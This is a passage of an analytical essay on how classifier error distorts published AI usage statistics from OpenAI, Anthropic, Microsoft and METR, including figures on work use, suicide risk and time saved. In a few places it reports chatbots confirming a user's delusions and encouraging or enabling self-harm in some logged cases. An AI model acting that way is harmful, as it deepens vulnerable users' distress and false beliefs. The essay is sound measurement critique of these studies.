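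The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the classifier's chance of error depends only on a message's true label. But a request to fix a Python function for a sales table and a note to a colleague about Friday's drinks may both be work, and the classifier will miss the second far more often. If the logs contain a larger share of borderline work messages than the validation sample, the classifier's sensitivity is lower in the logs, and the corrected percentage will also be wrong.

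The "expressing" figures from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan show how this can happen over time. At a false positive rate of 14%, the classifier would put at least 14% of conversations under expressing even if nobody expressed anything. But it put only a few percent of the conversations from three years earlier there. Correcting that early figure for a 14% false positive rate would give a negative share, which is impossible. Either the 194 validated conversations were unlike the rest, or the classifier made far fewer false positives when people's messages were shorter and plainer. If the false positive rate did increase, classifier errors account for some of the measured rise in expressing. To find out, someone would have to label early and late conversations separately.

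### The 2025 study against Signals 3.0

OpenAI's 2025 study and version 3.0 of Signals both cover July 2024 to June 2025 and, according to the documentation Rijo quotes, use the same instructions. But the work share in Signals starts about five percentage points higher.

The figures for seeking information also differ. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, the 2025 study found that this topic rose from 14% to 24% within a year. In Signals, it made up only about a fifth of messages more than a year later, after the smaller increase that Southern noted. People may have looked things up less after mid-2025, or version 3.0 may put the 2025 share lower than the study did. The June 2025 figure in the public monthly files would distinguish between these explanations.

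| Possible cause | What is documented |
|---|---|
| Different instructions | OpenAI says they are the same, with some doubt about the list of labels |
| A different model following them | Version 1.0's documentation mentions language-model classifiers but names no model |
| Different accounts in the pool | OpenAI lists the exclusions but not how many messages each removes |
| Different text shown to the model, such as fewer earlier messages | Version 1.0's documentation gives no length for the context |
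| Random sampling error | The sample sizes rule it out as the main cause |
| Weights for each day | OpenAI calls their effect minor in version 1.0 |

Two details raise doubt about the labels. Rijo counts 23 detailed labels in version 3.0, while version 1.0 had 24, which may only mean that one count leaves out "unclear". Rijo also describes a classifier that chooses between work, school and neither, while version 1.0 offered only work or not work. A school option would, if anything, take ambiguous essays and reports away from work, so it can't easily explain why version 3.0 starts with more work than the study.

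A different model could. If both versions use the same definition, and $\Delta s$ and $\Delta f$ are the changes in sensitivity and in the false positive rate, the gap between the two measured shares in any month is

$$m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}} = \Delta s \times p + \Delta f \times (1 - p)$$

About half of messages were about work in the summer of 2024, so a five-point gap requires $\Delta s$ and $\Delta f$ to add up to about 10 points. This would happen if, for example, sensitivity rose from 0.85 to 0.95 and $\Delta f$ were zero. That is a large change, but a believable one, because the two-line instruction gives the model no rule for many borderline cases.

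The formula also predicts how the gap should change as the true share of work messages falls. If the new model correctly labels more work messages, the gap should shrink to about three points when 30% of messages are about work. If it wrongly labels more private messages as work, the gap should grow to seven. Anyone with both sets of monthly figures could check this. A shrinking gap would not prove that the model had changed, because excluding deleted accounts should also affect the oldest months most. A growing gap would be stronger evidence, since excluding those accounts could hardly cause it.

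Version 1.0 is easier to compare with version 3.0 than the study is, because the two versions share 18 months, from July 2024 to December 2025, and OpenAI has documented version 1.0's sample and instructions in detail. There was also a release between them, since Rijo reports that OpenAI raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million in version 3.0 and restated earlier months. At least 700,000 messages in each restated month must therefore be new to the dataset, and OpenAI probably labelled them with a recent model. If it also relabelled the rest, the trend within version 3.0 is more trustworthy than any comparison between versions. If it kept the old labels, each of those months mixes the errors of two models.

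The documentation rules out some minor causes of the gap but doesn't show which of the major ones is responsible. Citing the 2025 paper wouldn't help, because it was published in September 2025 and couldn't have recorded which model labelled messages in 2026. Aaron Chatterji and David Deming worked on both the 2025 study and *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), so OpenAI presumably has people who know the answer. Running the old and new models on the same few thousand messages from July 2024 would show how much of the gap comes from the model, and the rest would have to come from the accounts or the processing.

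### Publishing error rates

OpenAI's version 1.0 documentation describes instructions and privacy in detail but gives no sensitivity, specificity or kappa, and it refers readers to the 2025 paper for details of the data pipeline. Its formula for the published shares has a term for privacy noise but none for classifier error, so they are uncorrected measured shares. Any error rates OpenAI measured for the 2025 paper would apply to Signals only if the same model were still labelling similar messages.

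Anthropic and Microsoft have published checks of some of their methods, such as Clio's accuracy and Tomlinson's kappas, but readers can't correct a percentage using only an overall accuracy or a kappa. For each yes-or-no category, they need the four counts in a table like the one for the 1,000 messages above. They also need new counts whenever the model changes, and separate counts for the main languages. The same counts are needed when a model judges whether a conversation succeeded, although the human labels are harder to trust in that case.

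Without such counts, readers can still estimate how much classifier error could change the result. If we guess that the sensitivity and specificity of OpenAI's work classifier are each between 0.85 and 0.95, a measured share of 32.2% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 22% to 34%. The true share would be highest if the classifier missed 15% of work and mislabeled 5% of non-work as work, and lowest if those two error rates were swapped.

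## Counting rare and sensitive conversations

If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of non-work messages as work, OpenAI's figure of 32.2% for work messages is less than a percentage point too high. The same error rate would make a count of people planning suicide useless. Perhaps one or two conversations in a thousand belong to that category, so the classifier would wrongly flag about ten conversations for every one or two that belong there.

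### More false positives than true cases

Suppose 0.15% of conversations belong to a category and a classifier finds 90% of them. Out of a million conversations, it correctly flags 1,350. The number it wrongly flags depends on its specificity.

| Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 1.13% |
| 0.999 | 1,350 | 999 | 0.23% |
| 0.9999 | 1,350 | 100 | 0.14% |

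A specificity of 0.99, which would be excellent for most categories, makes the measured share here more than seven times the true share. Precision, the fraction of flagged conversations that belong in the category, is only about one in eight. Sensitivity matters much less. If it fell from 0.90 to 0.60 with specificity at 0.999, the measured share would only drop from 0.23% to 0.19%.

False positives also make real changes harder to notice. If the true share doubled to 0.30%, the share flagged by the classifier in the first row would rise from 1.13% to 1.27%, which few readers would find alarming.

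It is hard to establish whether a classifier's specificity is 0.99 or 0.9999. Suppose people confirm that 3,000 randomly chosen conversations don't belong to the category, and the classifier flags none of them. A classifier with false positive rate $f$ has a probability of $(1-f)^n$ of passing such a test on $n$ conversations. Setting that probability to 5% gives

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which is 0.1% for 3,000 conversations. The perfect result therefore rules out only false positive rates above about 0.1%. If this classifier reported a share of 0.15% and its sensitivity was 0.90, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.17%. Lowering the limit on false positives to 0.01% would take 30,000 confirmed negatives.

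### Looking for likely cases first

Most of the conversations labeled in a random sample are clearly not crises. If 0.15% of all conversations are crises, random samples of 1,000 contain an average of 1.5, and more than a fifth of such samples contain none. Researchers can estimate the share more precisely by oversampling likely cases and then correcting for the oversampling.

For example, a cheap classifier might divide a million conversations into 10,000 that look risky and 990,000 that don't. People label 500 from each group and find 70 true cases among the risky ones and none among the others. Of all the labelled conversations, 7% are true cases, but the risky group supplied half the labels and makes up only 1% of the logs. The estimate has to weight each group by its real size:

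$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h = 0.01 \times 14\% + 0.99 \times 0\% = 0.14\%$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of all conversations in group $h$, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of true cases among the ones people labelled.

The risky group's contribution has a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the other group, because finding no cases in 500 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, four times the whole estimate. Labelling 10,000 conversations from that group and still finding no cases would reduce its possible contribution to 0.03 points. Targeted sampling can measure precision with few labels, but estimating how many cases were missed by the classifier that sorted the conversations still takes many.

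Error rates from a targeted sample need the same correction. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model apply 28 codes to the chat logs of people who had become delusional while using chatbots. For each code, they checked 10 messages the model had flagged and 10 random messages, 560 in all. The false positive rate was 75% in the flagged half, 12% in the random half and 31% overall. Only the 12% describes ordinary messages in those logs. The 75% is high largely because of how the messages were chosen, since a flagged message that doesn't fit the code is nearly always there because the model made a mistake.

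For the two most sensitive codes, two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%), but only 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%). Reading every flagged message removes the false positives, apart from any the readers misjudge, but it can't reveal cases the model missed. The gap between 85% and 62% shows that a model's precision for one sensitive category may not apply to another, even in the same logs.

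### One flag can count a whole user

Companies often report sensitive categories as a share of users. If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of ordinary conversations, and a user has $n$ of them in a week, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If $f$ is 1 in 10,000 and $n$ is 20, the classifier wrongly flags about 0.2% of users each week. Someone with two conversations has a 0.02% chance of a false flag, and someone with 100 has a 1% chance. Heavy users will therefore look more troubled than light users even if they aren't.

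This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A novelist writing about a suicidal character might be wrongly flagged every evening. If each wrongly flagged user received five false flags on average, the same number of errors would affect only about 0.04% of users. Counting users also raises sensitivity. If someone in crisis has three relevant conversations and the classifier has a 70% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 97% of the time.

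OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October 2025, gives shares of both users and messages.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The hypothetical classifier above, which correctly labels 99.99% of ordinary conversations, would flag a larger share of users than any of these through false positives alone. Unless most users have far fewer than 20 conversations a week, OpenAI's system must make fewer mistakes or make them repeatedly about the same people. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement whether a single flag is enough to count a user.

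The two suicide figures also have different definitions. The user share (0.15%) counts users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message share (0.05%) also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide with or without a plan. If a user writes that everyone would be better off without them, that message might count towards the 0.05% even if the user doesn't count towards the 0.15%.

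OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve, and that later measurements may not be comparable. In a footnote, it explains that finding a useful fraction of the dangerous conversations means tolerating some false positives. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But OpenAI doesn't report its own system's precision or sensitivity, or say whether it corrected the percentages for false positives.

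The announcement contains other percentages that readers could mistake for such a check. Clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were at risk. The new model scored 91% on a test about suicide and self-harm, but this test also evaluated its replies. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, calls this score "crisis response accuracy", which readers could easily take to mean that ChatGPT detects 91% of crises.

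Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the three user shares together would count them more than once. The share of users who show at least one kind is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

### From 0.15% to a number of people

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them is more than 1.2 million. Çelebi fairly reports this as "over a million people each week", but the article *ChatGPT* on the German technology news site Heise reports the same percentage as "Millions of people".

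If OpenAI made no correction, the 1.2 million is the number of users its system flagged. To estimate how many users really showed these signs, we would multiply that number by the system's precision and divide by its sensitivity. Both are unknown, so the values in this table are guesses.

| Precision | Sensitivity | Users who really showed the signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | About 330,000 |
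| 0.50 | 0.90 | About 670,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.2 million |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | About 2.2 million |

Even a good classifier could produce the 900,000 wrongly flagged users implied by the first row. If people averaged 20 conversations a week and nobody received more than one false flag, that would be one error in about 18,000 conversations. The published information probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "somewhere between a few hundred thousand and a couple of million." The low end is still a great many people, so the case for improving ChatGPT's replies doesn't depend on the exact number, but a claim that the number had risen by a fifth would need a much more precise estimate.

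The weekly figure also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total. The result, 62 million, would be correct only if different people appeared every week. If the same people came back each week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress either, since many of these people may have been suicidal before they opened it.

OpenAI couldn't realistically have people check every flagged user. Checking 1.2 million users at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that can't keep up with disturbing messages. But reviewing a random 500 of the flagged users would estimate precision to within about four percentage points. If that team records its judgements, OpenAI may already have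 much of the data it needs for such an estimate.

### Emotional use among heavy users

An average doesn't show whether a few people account for most of a rare behaviour. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, therefore focused on heavy users. On each day of the study, the researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users speak with ChatGPT, and kept following them. They compared them with a random group of voice users.

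The researchers ran 25 classifiers on over 3 million conversations. Five checked for broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 checked for particular cues, such as the chatbot using a pet name, and ran only if a related broad classifier had returned a positive result. This produced about 36 million classifications. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of the research, rounds this up to nearly 40 million "interactions". A reader could mistake that figure for the number of conversations, which was less than a tenth as large.

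About 6,000 of the heavy users held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most cues, the majority of these users triggered the classifier rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. If nine users in ten triggered a classifier in 0.5% of conversations and the tenth did so in 30%, the average would be about 3.5%, which is not close to any user's actual rate.

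OpenAI concludes that emotional engagement is rare in ordinary use, but the study doesn't estimate how common it is among all ChatGPT users. The researchers chose the heavy users because they were unusual, the comparison group also used voice, and the analysis covered only English conversations.

Long conversations create the same problem as busy users. In parts of the study, the classifier examined each message separately, and a conversation counted as positive if any one message did. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this favours false positives in long conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, the chance of a false flag would be about 1% for a conversation with 10 messages and about 10% for one with 100. For the heavy users, the researchers avoided this by giving the classifier the whole conversation, although it might then overlook a single remark in a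 long chat.

The researchers checked the classifiers against a small set of internal examples and report no error rates. Surveys provide some independent support. Among roughly 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is decent evidence that the classifiers can tell more emotional users from less emotional ones, but it does little to confirm the exact percentages, because false positives spread evenly across users would inflate the percentages without changing how users rank.

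The study's experiment shows that a rate from one part of a product can mislead. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. The researchers then randomly assigned people to text or to one of two voice personalities for 28 days, and 981 of 2,539 recruits completed the study. In the experiment, the cues were no longer clearly more common in voice, and the chatbot's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text. The earlier difference probably arose because people who want emotional contact choose voice.

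### Grading how harmful a conversation is

Anthropic has studied conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs or take over their decisions. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measured the potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and four measured risk factors such as vulnerability and emotional attachment.

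| What Claude Opus 4.5 found | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action against their own values | 0.018% |

In one example of severe potential, Claude confirms a user's belief that intelligence agencies are stalking them. A typical sign of the last kind is that a user sends an ex-partner a message Claude wrote, then comes back to say "it wasn't me".

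The result depends heavily on the threshold for "severe". The researchers grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, which is about 0.5% of the sample and six times the share rated severe. If Opus had wrongly rated just one in 20 of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the severe total.

The human check was too small to rule this out. One person rated 50 English conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. The 96% counts a moderate case that Opus called severe as agreement, so it is little use for checking counts of severe cases. The 50 conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe, so without reweighting, the 74% doesn't describe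 ordinary traffic.

The low measured share limits the false positive rate. If only 0.076% of conversations received a severe label, the classifier can't have wrongly given that label to much more than 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument for their two classifiers for signs of actual harm, which they adjusted using a handful of examples. However, a low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision. About 1% of the conversations that passed the screening were labelled severe, so wrongly labelling 1% of them could produce the entire figure.

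Missed cases probably affect the severe share less than the share with signs of actual harm. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening removed about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on any scale. Correcting for that would raise the severe share from 0.076% to about 0.086%. Actual harm is harder to detect because most people who regret following Claude's advice presumably never return to the conversation to say so. The researchers consider these shares likely lower bounds, which is reasonable only if false positives are few, since false positives inflate the shares.

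Clustering the flagged conversations revealed some false positives without anyone having to read the conversations. One classifier was meant to flag users who treat Claude as a superior, but one of the largest clusters was of users who ordered Claude to call *them* "Master". Another cluster included computer code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". Conversations rated as showing moderate vulnerability included fiction about characters in crisis. Companies that don't let staff read private logs could use this method for any rare category, although the researchers noticed that the cluster summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

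The overall rates also depend on what else people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of the sample, so if programmers moved to Claude Code, the overall rate on Claude.ai would rise even if nothing else changed.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This figure counts conversations, not people. They justify the 100 million by citing ChatGPT's size, so the calculation applies Claude's rate to another company's traffic, even though they expect rates to vary substantially between providers.

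They found an increase between late 2024 and late 2025 among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. This is weak evidence of a trend among all users. As Claude improved, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about simple failures, which would have made emotional conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

### Known cases without a rate

The chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed have the opposite strengths. The researchers knew that harm had occurred because users or their relatives reported it, and journalists had corroborated some of the events. The logs contain 391,562 messages from 19 participants, many of whom came through a support group. The study excluded any log without evidence of delusions.

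| Source | Who or what it covers | Main figure | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All weekly ChatGPT users | 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania | No error rates given |
| Sharma and colleagues | Random Claude conversations | 0.076% have severe potential to distort beliefs | 50 conversations |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 people who came to harm | 15.5% of user messages show delusional thinking | 560 messages, plus every message flagged as suicidal or violent |

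The first two percentages are almost equal by coincidence. A ChatGPT user with signs of psychosis counts in OpenAI's figure even if ChatGPT gently contradicts them. Anthropic's figure depends on whether Claude confirmed a false belief, and the user may be perfectly well. The 15.5% can't be compared with either, because everyone in that study had delusions. It also doesn't describe a typical participant, because one person's log contains 31% of all the messages.

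If users wrote about half of the 391,562 messages in the logs, the 69 messages confirmed as suicidal are about 0.035% of user messages. OpenAI's figure for all of ChatGPT is higher, at 0.05%, even though the people in the logs were in far more trouble than the average user. The most likely reason is that Moore and colleagues counted only messages that the model scored at least nine out of ten and that two people then confirmed. OpenAI's figure includes implicit signs and an unknown number of false positives.

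The logs are better for studying what happens after such a message. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. These percentages come from 69 messages by at most 19 people, so they don't show how often chatbots fail in general.

Known cases could also help companies estimate sensitivity, which is hard to estimate from random samples because they contain so few true cases. Most of the identifiable messages in these logs were exchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the participants' consent, OpenAI could run its psychosis classifier on their conversations and count how many of the 19 it flags. If it flagged 17, the estimated sensitivity would be 89%, with a 95% range from about 67% to 99%. That estimate would apply only to severe, long-running cases, and the classifier would probably miss a larger share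 of people whose delusions had just begun.

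## When the classifier judges success, skill and time saved

A transcript usually shows what someone asked for, but rarely whether the answer was useful or how long the person would have taken without it. Anthropic now publishes figures on both, which it gets by having Claude judge the transcripts.

### The January 2026 measures

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced nine of these judgements, grouped under five headings.

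| Heading | What Claude judges | Claude.ai, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Time a professional would need without AI | 3.1 hours |
| | Time the user spent with Claude | 15.4 minutes |
| | Whether the conversation contains several tasks | 9% do |
| Skills | Whether the user could have done the task alone | 88% could |
| | Years of education needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 |
| | Years of education needed to understand the reply | 12.2 |
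| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 46%, 19%, 35% |
| Autonomy | How much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |

Autonomy is about decisions, so translating a paragraph into French scores low even when the user hands over the whole job.

The wording of the two time questions comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), with only slight changes in the January version. One asks "how many hours a competent professional would need to complete the tasks" that Claude did, assuming the professional already has the skills, background information and tools. The other asks how many minutes the user spent. For this estimate, Claude is supposed to consider typing and reading speeds and any relevant time spent running code or following suggestions outside the conversation. Claude can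 only guess the time spent outside the conversation.

The 3.1 hours without Claude and the 15 minutes with it describe different people, so they don't show a twelvefold speed-up. Without Claude, a parent who has never written a contract might have needed a week, and a lawyer with a good template ten minutes. The education measure has a similar problem because it rates the text, not the user, so if a tenant pastes in a clause from the lease, Claude rates the writing of the landlord's lawyer.

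The averages also depend on how Anthropic calculates them. Its earlier study, from the same autumn, put the average time without AI at 1.4 hours, about half the later figure. The difference probably comes from the calculation rather than from people bringing longer tasks. The earlier study took the median for each O\*NET task before averaging, which gives very little weight to a few very long jobs.

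### How Anthropic checked the judgements

In one of two tests of the time estimates, Anthropic reworded the question about professionals and put the different versions to Claude for 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a log scale, so the wording matters little, but the estimates could still be consistently too high or too low.

The second test compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. Claude's rank correlation with the real times was 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, and Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse. The gap is wider on a log scale, where the correlations are 0.46 and 0.67. On that scale, Claude's estimates account for about a fifth of the variation in real times, and the developers' for nearly half. Claude saw only a title and description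 of each task, so it may do better with a full transcript. The test used a different and much shorter question, covered only software, and didn't check the estimates of time spent with Claude.

For the other measures, a researcher labelled a small set of conversations that Anthropic had permission to read because users had left feedback on them. A simple question about success matched the human ratings better than a complicated one. Appel and colleagues dropped the classifiers that did badly. They call the remaining nine "directionally accurate" and warn that none is exact.

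That should be enough for some comparisons, but not all. Claude judged 78% of conversations about managing personal life successful, but only 61% of those about software. Programmers paste in the error message when their code fails, while hardly anyone comes back to report a bad packing list. Some of the 17-point gap may exist because software failures are more likely to show up in the conversation.

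In June 2026 Anthropic added a classifier that sorts the main thing Claude produced into more than 30 types of output. It found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. I trust this label more than the one for success, because a reader can see from a transcript whether Claude wrote a recipe or a database query. The label doesn't show what happened to the output, so a report that the user deleted counts the same as one that went to a client.

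The new labels also help explain the education measure. On average, replies require about a year more education than prompts, but the gap is 2.6 years for images and graphics and close to zero for emails and academic papers. Anthropic suggests that people write short, informal prompts when they want something built, while prompts for an email or a paper often include a draft in the same style as the result.

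### From minutes saved to economic growth

Anthropic's best-known use of the time estimates is a calculation of how much AI could raise US labour productivity. In simplified form, the annual gain over ten years is

$$g \approx \frac{1}{10}\sum_o w_o \sum_t f_{o,t}\,\ln\frac{T_t}{A_t}$$

Here $w_o$ is occupation $o$'s share of all US wages, $f_{o,t}$ is the share of its working time that goes to task $t$, and $T_t$ and $A_t$ are how long that task takes without and with AI. Tasks that don't appear in the Claude sample contribute nothing. Wages come from official statistics, but Claude estimated the other three inputs. For instance, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.

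The result is an extra 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, which would roughly double the recent rate. Anthropic presents this as an exercise, not a forecast, and assumes for it that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve.

The time with AI is probably the weakest input. If a task takes 60 minutes alone and 12 with Claude, it contributes $\ln 5 = 1.61$. If the user then spends another 12 minutes checking and fixing the result, it contributes only $\ln 2.5 = 0.92$. If every task were like this one, the 1.8 points would fall to about 1.0. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for work after the chat. Its average time saving of 80% is also larger than the savings in the randomised trials it cites, although those trials used earlier models. They found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case the work took longer with AI.

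In January, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation, this time multiplying each task's log saving by its success rate. They also tried a version that accounts for bottlenecks. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom.

| What the estimate allows for | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Failures as well | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
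| Failures and strong bottlenecks | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

Counting failures therefore removes a third of the estimate for Claude.ai and almost half of it for the API. This reduction may still be too small. Appel and colleagues justify multiplying by the success rate with a case in which workers use Claude only for the parts of a task it can do. If workers have to find out by trying, each failure means they save no time and also lose the time spent on the attempt. With a success rate of 67%, the 60-minute task would take 12 minutes with Claude and, a third of the time, another 60 minutes without it, for an average of about 32 minutes. Its contribution would drop to 0.63, and the estimate of 1.8 points would fall to about 0.7. However, a conversation that Claude marks as a failure may still have saved the user some work.

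The choice of which tasks to include affects the estimate more than any of this. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a million, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points. Without it, the estimate would be about 5 points. The cutoff isn't arbitrary, since it is close to the one that privacy rules had imposed on the earlier, smaller sample. But the agreement between the two Claude.ai estimates isn't evidence that 1.8 is right.

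METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran a small study that gives a better idea of how transcript estimates compare with people's own. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. It calculated how long the work took with AI from when people typed their messages, which is surely better than asking a model to guess. A GPT-5 grader estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. The speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

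METR considers these figures a soft upper bound on the real gains. In most of 34 test cases, the grader's estimate of the time without AI was longer than a human's. Several staff members also estimated their own speed-up at the end of the day, and all their answers were below the transcript estimate. In a sample of eight pieces of one person's work, about 47% of the estimated time was for work they wouldn't have done without AI, so doing it faster didn't free up that time for something else.

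### Do people get better at using Claude?

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that conversations succeeded more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The raw difference was about 5 percentage points. It fell to about 3 when Anthropic compared people only within the same O\*NET task and narrow type of request, such as valuing a particular company, and rose to about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the Claude model, the purpose and the country.

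Anthropic's preferred explanation is that people learn by doing. But as with its figures on personal use, early adopters may have been different from the start, or less satisfied users may have left. Departures alone could have a large effect. If half of all newcomers succeed in 80% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 60%, and nobody improves, newcomers average 70%. If half of the less successful group then leaves within six months, the remaining users average 73%. The controls can't remove this difference, because two people making the same request in the same country can still differ in skill.

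Following individuals over time avoids this problem. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tracked 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The most active users completed more tasks than the others, but they already differed in their earliest conversations. Within individuals, completion rose by only 0 to 2% over time. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes. Copilot in 2024 was a simpler product than Claude in 2026, so people may have had less to learn. Still, this makes me think most of Anthropic's 4 points comes from who the long-standing users are.

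Some of it may also come from the grader. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to label task completion, then checked the labels against two people's judgments. The two people agreed with each other on only 62% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.25, and the model's kappa with each of them was 0.29 and 0.12. Many of the WildChat conversations that the model marked incomplete had no concrete task, such as one where the user just said "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a measure of how concrete the request was.

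Long-standing Claude users write prompts that need more education to understand, and they use Claude more for work. If Claude recognises success more reliably when the request is clear, these users will look more successful than newer ones even when both groups get equally good answers. For example, suppose both groups succeed 75% of the time, but the grader misses 15% of the successes among experienced users and 20% among newer ones. The measured rates would be about 64% and 60%, and that gap would account for nearly all of the observed difference.

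Some evidence suggests that the classifier doesn't simply prefer educated prose. On Claude.ai, tasks whose prompts need a college education have a success rate of 66%, compared with 70% for those that need less than a high school education. But the preference could be hidden if the 66% group's tasks are harder. Anthropic could test for it by rewriting clumsy prompts in fluent English and grading the conversations again. Because Claude's answers would stay the same, any change in the success rate would come from the grader.

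### Claude grading Claude

According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the responses in most of the conversations in the January edition, and Appel and colleagues also used it to classify them. The model was therefore mostly judging its own answers. If it gave someone the wrong tax threshold because it had learned the wrong number, it would probably mark the answer correct for the same reason.

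Users often don't expose such mistakes either. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of these users sent only one message, so they had no chance to object, but even in longer conversations the share was 50%. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same prompts, but users still would not have remarked on most of their failures.

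Potts and Sudhof note that the labelling may have worked partly because the grader was far more capable than the models it graded. Sonnet 4.5 had no such advantage when it graded itself. They also found that Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed on failures with a kappa of 0.62 when both read the transcripts, and 0.84 when both read only a shared list of signals that models had extracted from the transcripts. Two graders that read the same list will also repeat its mistakes, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the labels are more accurate.

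Claude classified only 49% of API records as successes, so grading its own work doesn't seem to make it very lenient. Appel and colleagues suggest that people on Claude.ai do better because they can correct Claude as they go. But some API records come from the middle of a job, and a grader may well mark an unfinished step as a failure. METR found the opposite error in Claude Code transcripts. Its grader tended to count a task as successful when someone quit without complaining, and missed cases where the person started again in a new session.

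These problems also affect Anthropic's analysis of success by task length. Its API data suggest that Claude succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours, and a straight line fitted to the Claude.ai data reaches 50% at about 19 hours. METR's benchmark gives 2 hours for the same model. Anthropic explains that its users choose tasks they expect Claude to succeed at and break long ones into steps, so the 19-hour figure doesn't measure what Claude could do alone.

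Coding sessions often contain firmer evidence of success than an opinion, such as a program that passes its tests, while nothing comparable exists for advice about a marriage. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, looks for verifiable evidence that people accomplished what they set out to do.

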